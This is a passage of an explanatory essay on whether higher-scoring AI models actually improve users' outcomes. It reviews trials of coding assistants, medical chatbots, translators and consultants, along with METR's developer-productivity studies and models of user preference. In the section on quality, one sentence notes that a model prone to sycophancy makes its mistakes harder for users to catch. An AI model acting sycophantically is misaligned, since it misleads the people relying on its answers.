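A user can dislike a model and still finish a job faster with it, so ratings are not enough to determine whether higher-scoring models improve people's results. Researchers asked the same question about search engines long before chat assistants existed. In the standard test, which resembled an AI benchmark, they ran a fixed set of queries on a fixed collection of documents, and a program scored each engine by how high it ranked the documents that experts had judged relevant.

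In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), William Hersh, Andrew Turpin and colleagues had people carry out search tasks with two ranking methods, one of which scored much higher than the other on this kind of test. People did not do reliably better with the higher-scoring method. A year later Turpin and Hersh examined the searches to find out why. The higher-scoring method had kept its advantage on the queries people typed themselves, and it did place relevant documents nearer the top. They concluded that people with the weaker method most likely just found what they needed further down the list, which would mean the better ranking saved people little more than some scrolling.

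### Programmers with stronger and weaker assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on coding assistants. They recruited 243 programmers, about 80% of them computer science students, to solve small Python tasks in a web-based code editor. A control group of 39 worked without AI. Everyone else had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Each person had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as possible. The models received a task's description only if the programmer typed it in, because real assistants aren't told in advance what the user wants.

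People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. Those with CodeLlama-7b, a small Meta model with the lowest benchmark score, took about 10 seconds longer. The larger CodeLlama-34b saved people 64 seconds, GPT-3.5 saved 78 and GPT-4o saved 60, although only the figure for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. None of the models increased the number of tasks people finished, perhaps because people only had time for three or four in 35 minutes.

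Higher benchmark scores were associated with faster work, but a larger increase in score did not bring a larger increase in speed. Among the chat assistants, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8.3% faster. People using GPT-4o were no faster than those using GPT-3.5, although the researchers added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment.

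Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher scores may bring no practical benefit. Their data are compatible with that but do not establish it, because each model's group had only about 25 to 35 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.3% gain (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. The interval for the 22.8% gain runs from 2.8% to 38.7% faster. These intervals overlap widely, so the two gains could be the same size.

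Models also seemed to help least with algorithmic puzzles, the kind of problem that makes up HumanEval. People with a model spent 26.3% less time on tasks that involved rearranging data and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on puzzles taken from HumanEval itself. This pattern is tentative because the whole experiment had only 17 tasks.

Companies that sell coding assistants rarely have a control group to time their customers against, but they can easily count how often people accept a suggestion. That count records preference, and in this experiment it would have misled them. Programmers accepted 15% of the suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9% of those from CodeLlama-7b and 5% of those from CodeLlama-34b, even though CodeLlama-34b appeared to save time and CodeLlama-7b did not. They also rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful of the three. Some of the reasons appear in their comments.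 More than half of those who commented on its suggestions complained that it lacked context, for example because it wrote in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, which annoyed people but did not measurably slow their work.

Programmers' behaviour after accepting a suggestion was more informative. They often accept one just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code remained unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the time savings. Three models are too few to show that persistence is a good proxy in general, but here it did not rank the least useful model above a more useful one.

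### What gets lost in the conversation

A benchmark gives the model the whole question, but users type whatever occurs to them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much of one model's lead over another remains when users write the prompts. They took 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice exam for language models. They first gave each question, with its answer options, to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Then they paid people to answer the same questions with the help of one of the models, chatting with it however they liked.

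On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, and to 5 among people who had first tried to answer the question alone.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank because users often failed to get GPT-4o's best answer and sometimes caught Llama's mistakes. Users asked the question more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Some asked a related question instead, or left out information that a maths problem needed. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when tested alone. In 64% of them, GPT-4o never gave the user the correct answer. Llama made more mistakes, so users had more opportunities to notice one. Users working with Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44%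 of questions and less accurate on 39%.

People still did better with a model than without one. Those who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers when they used a model, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. However, they had little incentive to be careful, since the bonus was ten cents for each correct answer. Someone with a problem of their own might describe it more carefully.

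People have good reason to take care when they seek medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

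Each participant imagined being the patient, decided how to respond and named the medical conditions that led to that decision. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

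To find out where the knowledge went missing, Bean, Payne and colleagues searched the conversations for the relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the columns suggests that users left out information the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people described the terrible headache to GPT-4o in similar words, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly, a warning sign of bleeding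 around the brain. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users left about half of those mentions out of their answers. A typical conversation contained about two possible conditions, and 34.0% of all the conditions the models suggested were relevant. Of the conditions users wrote down at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so users chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

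The models' exam scores did not predict how well people would do when using them. The models mostly passed when tested on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, but in several scenarios users were less than 20% accurate even though the exam score was above 80%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

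The comparison with the models alone is somewhat harsh, because doctors had written the scenarios to contain everything needed for a decision, and real patients have no such text. The participants were also paid a flat £2.25 to act out the scenarios. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts, but may be too frightened to describe it well. The control group faced the same artificial task, though, so the finding that the models did not help does not depend on how realistic the task was. Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the trial, as saying that "people struggle to get useful advice" from models that do have the medical knowledge.

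All three models date from 2024 and are obsolete. More recent work suggests that better design can recover some of the losses. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents for assessing everyday symptoms. Agents that interviewed the user did better than those that left the user to guide the chat, as one would expect if patients don't know which symptoms matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an assistant that asks for context with the model it was trained from, and found the assistant more helpful. Their preference does not show that they ended up better informed.

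Users with some training can gain a great deal from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 34 students with a language model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for 34 students without one. For one patient, who had a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did. Students know which findings to report, and the control group had little chance of finding the answer. The British participants knew less, but they had common conditions that they could look up.

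However, even experts can be misled by a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who deal with skin conditions each worked through 16 questions without knowing that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model improved their accuracy overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have.

### Thirteen models at the office

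The trials with students and physicians compared having a model with having none. To learn whether a better model gives people better results, researchers need to give people models of different strengths. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or none. Merali compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is closely linked to how well models perform on tests. With each tenfold increase in compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, a small but useful improvement. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones.

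Merali then ran a larger experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and published it under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's error-ridden report on whether a client should open a textile factory in Greece. Experienced people in the same field graded the work out of seven. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if they scored five or more.

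In the experiment, people took about 8% less time for each year of model progress, measured by release date. The reduction was larger for analysis and writing tasks, at about 10.7% a year. For tasks that also required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the estimated reduction was 4.8%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The models worked through a plain chat window with little access to tools, so today's agents might do better on those multi-step tasks.

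The 8% figure partly reflects the difference between having a model and having none, so it is not clean evidence that newer models beat older ones. Merali included the people without AI in the calculation and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The comparison by compute covers only people who had a model. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in compute went with about 6% less time, but an effect at least that large would turn up about three times in ten if compute made no difference. The printed standard error implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali used this uncertain estimate to attribute 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to better methods.

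The results for quality are clearer. Merali also had the graders mark answers to the analysis and writing tasks that the models produced on their own. Those grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest models averaged between five and six, or slightly more. People working alone averaged 3.5, and people with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved on a weak model's draft but handed in worse work than a strong model would have produced by itself.

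Merali suggests that users stop once their work reaches a fixed standard. This is puzzling, because the average grade of 4.3 was below the five that doubled people's pay, so many of those with the strongest models could have earned another $15 by pasting in the model's answer. Perhaps they could not tell that it was better than their own, in which case stronger models alone would do little for them. Or they may have given the model only part of the task, whereas Merali provided the complete task when testing the models alone. Those users would benefit from a model that asks for the missing information.

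### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

In all these experiments, people did tasks that researchers had set. When people do their own work, they choose which model to use, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) collected public pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from seven days in the summer of 2026. Developers merged, or accepted into the code, 91.7% of those made with Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those made with Claude Fable 5, a much higher-scoring model. But the two models had different users with different habits. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 percentage points and could have been chance.

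A better comparison became possible on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, when a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to the model for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. (OpenAI later found many broken tasks in this benchmark.) An event like this is called a natural experiment because it changes one thing for some people, for reasons unrelated to their work.

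Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and recorded the share of their pull requests merged within seven days. Comparing this merge rate before and after they lost access to the model would not be enough, since holidays or a change at GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, could also affect it. Hua therefore used difference-in-differences, with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 as a control group. Suppose the Fable users' merge rate fell from 93% to 90% when they lost the model, while the control group's fell from 92% to 91%. The Fable users' rate would have fallen by one point anyway, as the control group's did, so the loss of Fable 5 accounts for the other two points. This method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

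The actual calculation does this for every pull request at once:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_{\text{before}} B_{it} + \beta_{\text{first}} F_{it} + \beta_{\text{return}} R_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*Y* is 1 if a pull request that developer *i* opened on day *t* was merged within a week, and 0 if not. α is that developer's usual merge rate, and γ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that day. *B*, *F* and *R* mark the Fable users' pull requests from before the model's release, its first three days and the two weeks after its return. Each β is the difference between that period and the suspension, and ε is what remains unexplained. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of the β for the first three days and the β for the two weeks after its return.

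The estimate was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check, the β for the period before the release should be close to zero, because the developers had no access to Fable 5 then or during the suspension. It was −2.6, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. That is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was looking for, which suggests how much the figures vary even when access doesn't change.

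Developers with access to Fable 5 did not necessarily use it for every pull request. In the first three days, 82% of the Fable users' pull requests named the model, but after its return 27% did. If the whole effect came from pull requests that used Fable 5, the estimated effect on each of those would be 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua also compared the work of 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after they upgraded from one Claude model to the next, across five releases. This gave a much more precise estimate. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The developers chose to upgrade, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the suspension. But the two results agree, and enthusiasts who upgrade in the first week seem more likely to make a new model look better than worse.

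The merge rate is a blunt measure of a better model's benefit because it has little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers got about 95% of their pull requests merged, and 84% of developers had all of theirs merged, so a better model could not raise the rate for that 84%. Among the Fable users, about 8% of pull requests went unmerged during the suspension. A true gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 had cut that share by about half.

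A merge also doesn't show that the work was good. Hua checked 2,019 of the pull requests and found that the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, nearly always without anyone else's approval and typically within half an hour. Most of these developers had to satisfy only themselves, whereas the maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench patches would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The manager of the garden centre would also have merged Model B's function quickly. The merge rate doesn't measure time saved either, because a developer would have merged the result whether or not Fable 5 had cut a two-hour job to one hour.

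Another weakness is the data's limited coverage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line crediting the model, but only about 1% of the merged pull requests made with it name the model in their description. When Hua repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests, with or without a named model, the estimate fell to 0.5 points. Giving each developer equal weight in that larger set raised it to 3.6 points, the only significant gain among more than a dozen variations. With that many variations, one significant result could be chance, but the typical developer may still get a small benefit that the heaviest users' pull requests obscure.

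### Why a higher score may not reach the user

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give coding agents work that the older model could already do. Some evidence supports this. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned as many files and proposed new features about as often, so people do not seem to have given the new models harder jobs. Hua also cites a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Mowshowitz's impression that Claude Fable 5.2 differs from its predecessor only on long or difficult work also fits this explanation.

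If this is right, a stronger model should help people get more done once they start to trust it with harder jobs. Three days or a week with a new model is hardly long enough for that. Even then, the merge rate may not rise, because harder jobs fail more often, and it could fall while developers get more done. We can't settle this with Hua's data, because the length of a job's description is a poor guide to its difficulty.

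The explanation does not apply to the other studies, where people using the models did poorly on tasks the models could do. Two-thirds of the people with an AI medical assistant failed to name a relevant condition, and professionals with the strongest models still averaged 4.3 out of 7.

Communication failures explain those results better. If so, a stronger model should help most where the user can easily hand over the whole problem, and least where the user must decide what to mention. Translators, who can paste in the entire text, worked faster and better with stronger models, while people playing patients, who had to choose which symptoms to report, missed most of what the models knew. The comparison is rough, because translators differ from patients in many other ways, but *ChatBench* found the same loss with the questions held constant. PULSE also fits this explanation, because its users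 were least happy with GPT-5 when they wanted something written from scratch.

Even perfect instructions would not help when users get a good answer and do not adopt it. This problem may get worse as models improve. Merali's results suggest that people can improve a draft that is about as good as their own work, but make a far better one worse. Communication probably explains less of what happened to Hua's developers, because a coding agent can read a project's files itself and the developers accepted nearly everything it produced.

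For those developers, the more obvious possible explanation is a lack of room to improve, so Hua tested it with measures that did have room. Developers got only about 75% of pull requests merged within an hour, and that share did not change when they had Fable 5 or after they upgraded. About 19% of the pull requests with automated checks failed at least one, and upgrading did not change that either. These results make it less likely that a large improvement in the code went unnoticed, although a project's checks catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

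The number of pull requests merged per week has no upper limit. After the upgrades, it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who had not switched, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That range includes gains most employers would welcome. Merali's estimated 8% saving in time would let someone finish nearly 9% more work, which is also within the interval. That estimate was for a full year of progress, while the upgrades Hua studied were often only a few months apart and might be expected to save less. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua's results count against large gains in finished work, but a modest saving of time could have gone undetected. To detect one, researchers would have to time people on their own projects, and such trials tend to be small. One by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers.

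## When users misjudge how much a model helps

In METR's trial, 16 developers took longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. Satisfaction ratings and surveys are evidence of a model's value only if users have some idea of how much it helped them, and this trial gives a reason to doubt that they do.

Users can misjudge how much time a model saved, how good its work was, and what they would have done without it. The garden centre manager made the first two mistakes by believing, before the bad mailing came to light, that the model had saved an hour and that its faulty list was clean. If a colleague could have removed the duplicates in five minutes with a spreadsheet command, the manager would also have been wrong about the alternative, and timing the work with the model would not have revealed that.

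### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job.

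Fixing the list first meant that AI could not influence which jobs developers chose or how they divided them up. Otherwise, they might have saved the jobs that suited AI for the days when they could use it. Because a coin flip assigned the jobs, the two sets differed in difficulty only by chance.

The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they were allowed to use AI, they could pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported the time they spent on each job, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

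To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*T* is the time job *i* took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *T̂* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$.

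In an exit survey, developers estimated how much AI had decreased or increased the time the jobs took. They answered with a multiplier, such as 2 for twice as fast or 0.5 for half as fast.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each job | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
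| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, where AI made almost no difference to how long the work took, the developers' average belief would still have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points. But that average comes from only 16 people, and some of them were probably right about themselves, since about a quarter seemed to work faster with AI.

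The developers seem to have known how long they worked. On jobs with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times they reported and 25% based on the length of the recordings. They misjudged how long the same job would have taken without AI, which they never saw. At the trial's average slowdown, a job that takes an hour without AI takes 71 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time on that job must believe it would have taken 89 minutes without AI.

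Experience did not correct them much either, as their average estimate of how much AI helped only moved from 24% to 20%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and writing it by hand. But a developer who loses an hour this way can still assume the task was hard. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, advises setting firm limits on the time spent with a language model (The Decoder, 2025).

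The forecasts were still informative about which jobs suited AI. AI did not slow developers down on the jobs where they expected to save the most time, and the slowdown was larger on jobs where they expected to save less. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that people can be too optimistic overall and still tell where a model helps more. If so, ratings may be better for comparing two models than for judging whether either is worth using. But the comparison is reliable only if users overrate both models by about the same amount, and in RealHumanEval programmers preferred a model that did not save them time to one that apparently did.

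### Newer tools and missing tasks

The 2025 slowdown was measured with models now several generations old, among people who knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, so it does not describe current tools. Even in 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers needed for a complex task by about 21%, although with a wide confidence interval.

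METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they did not trust the trial's results. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was −4% (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include the possibility that it slowed developers down.

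The main problem was that developers stayed out of the trial, or withheld tasks from it, when they expected AI to help most. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the unaffected five, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and those who ran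 several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's later results suggest larger gains, but they measure different things. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a much clearer advantage for a stronger model than Hua found in merged pull requests, perhaps because a script's running time leaves more room for improvement. But the pilot covered only one task and had no group working without AI.

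*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic from the same month. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It describes the company's progress, which also depends on computing power, so it cannot confirm what any employee believes about their own work.

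None of this shows whether people judge the newer tools more accurately. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study besides its own 2025 trial that had compared people's estimates with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. Someone who thought in early 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time, and still thinks so, may now be right or may be underestimating.

### Quality and the reviewer's time

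The 2025 trial provides less evidence about quality, because the projects' reviewers held the work to about the same standard whether or not developers used AI. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review with AI and 9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users are more likely to misjudge quality when nobody checks the work or when they know too little to check it themselves. Some physicians relied on a model's wrong answers about skin conditions even though they were working in their own field, and a model prone to sycophancy would make such mistakes harder to notice.

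Sometimes a colleague, rather than the user, finds the fault in a model's work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A developer at such a firm could accurately report that an agent had halved the time it took to write some code without knowing that a colleague had spent the afternoon reviewing it.

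Users or researchers can also miss an improvement in quality. Some developers in METR's second trial said that their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. If AI lets a developer write better tests in the same time, the developer will be right to report a benefit even though a comparison of times shows none.

### Three times as fast but not three times as valuable

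Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the question. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's.

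Both answers can be sincere, and even correct, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who has eight hours a day for writing documents and pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer needs both kinds of work, so METR defines the value of a day as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The best plan, with or without AI, is to spend half the day on each. That yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

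If someone asks how long today's work would have taken without AI, the answer is 24 hours:

$$\text{speed-up on today's work} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 4 \times 5}{8} = 3$$

But the engineer would never have spent 24 hours on that work. Without AI, the day would have gone on the old mixture of tasks, so the change in value is

$$\text{change in value} = \frac{\sqrt{4 \times 4}}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.8}} \approx 2.2$$

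The old mixture of tasks gives a third answer, a speed-up of about 1.7, because it takes 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. In general, the change in value lies between the speed-up on the old tasks and the speed-up on the new ones if people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their time to get the most value. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt those assumptions, and METR notes that the order could reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps.

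The gap can become much wider when AI makes a trivial job quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before for the rest. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without AI. But the academic would not have built the website at all without AI, and it may add almost nothing to the research. METR calls such a job a "Cadillac task". Even if every time estimate were exact, the academic would be wrong to tell a manager that AI had nearly quadrupled the value of their work, because that figure includes time they would never have spent.

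Some respondents may have made that mistake. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, agents seemed to be producing an impressive amount, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

The estimates of value are also less reliable than they seem. Two questions should have produced equivalent answers, one as a multiple and the other as the corresponding fraction, but the results differed noticeably. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to be realistic, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the medians may not hold for technical workers in general.

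### Less effort or more fun

Users may also want something other than speed. A programmer who finishes in the same time but is less tired, or enjoyed the work more, has benefited in a way that timing the task doesn't measure. One developer in the 2025 trial said that work with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that they did so only because they misjudged its speed.

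The trial's rules help to distinguish developers who misjudged AI's effect on their speed from those who had goals other than speed. Developers could always choose not to use AI, so anyone who cared only about speed and could tell when AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it. The average slowdown would then have been close to zero. If the slowdown was real, some developers must have misjudged the time or also wanted something other than speed. METR paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry.

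The developers may have kept using AI because they wanted easier work, but that doesn't explain their answers to the exit survey, which asked only about time. On average, they answered that AI made the work faster, whereas someone who had knowingly traded speed for comfort would have said it made the work slower. They may well have enjoyed working with AI too, and perhaps a job that takes less effort also seems shorter, but the trial did not test that.

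The refusals in the second trial are harder to interpret. Developers may avoid working without AI to save time or to save effort, so their refusals can't show how much time it saves them. METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of speed, which is surely right for the developer facing twenty hours of work by hand. But another wrote, when invited back, "I really like using AI!", and a third compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is less tiring as well as faster.

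The amount people would pay for AI is ambiguous in the same way. The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of productivity, partly because an employer receives most of the value of an employee's extra output. But the employee gets all the benefit of an easier day, which may account for some of the 29%.

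Enjoyment can even distort estimates that don't rely on anyone's opinion. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in research output at

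$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that went on coding. The model assumes that researchers divide their time so as to make the most progress. If they write extra code because doing it with AI is fun, the formula counts their entertainment as research. AI may also write longer code for the same job, or code that hardly anyone needs. Kwa still thinks that the gain is probably above 2, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

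Showing developers their own measured times would help establish whether they like the tool because they wrongly believe it saves them time or because it makes their work easier. Those who wanted speed would have a reason to use AI less on the jobs where it slowed them down, while those who wanted easier work could carry on as before, although an employer paying for the extra hours might disagree.

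## What users choose and what they endorse on reflection

Users' choices and ratings could be a poor guide to what they want even if users made none of these mistakes and every developer knew to the minute how much time a model had saved, because people often choose things they later regret.

### Four senses of wanting

A student has a statistics exam in a month and a problem sheet due tomorrow. The student asks a model for complete solutions and copies them out, which is a choice in the moment. A week later, the student answers a survey question about what kind of reply they like by ticking "full answers, clearly explained". This is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked.

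Then the student fails a mock exam, thinks about why, and decides that the model should only give hints from now on. A preference on reflection is what someone would want after considering the relevant facts. Welfare is how well things go for the person, and even a careful decision can fail to improve it. If the student never understood the basics, hints may not help. The student might learn more by studying a few complete solutions and then solving similar problems alone.

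A star rating given seconds after a reply falls between a choice in the moment and a stated preference. Measured benefit is closer to welfare, but it depends on which result a researcher measures. If a student uses a model to finish homework faster, a researcher who timed the homework would find that the model helped, while one who marked the student's exam might find that it did harm.

### When more use means less value

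Companies that run feeds of posts and videos know much more about what people watch than about whether they are glad they watched it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

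Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, which they call system 1 and system 2. The user views items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes straight on to the next without thinking about whether to stop. Otherwise the considered self decides. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item it wants is worth *v̄* on average, and viewing any item costs *W*, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the considered self's gains and losses as the user's real ones. For a user who visits, the expected results are

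$$\text{net value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction 1/(1 − *q*) is the number of items the user wants to see, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number they view after they have had enough. Both add to the time spent, but the extra items reduce the value. Suppose *v̄* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. Each wanted item then brings a net gain of 0.5, and each extra item brings a loss of 1.

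| Feed | Wanted items | Extra items | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More interesting (*q* ≈ 0.93) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

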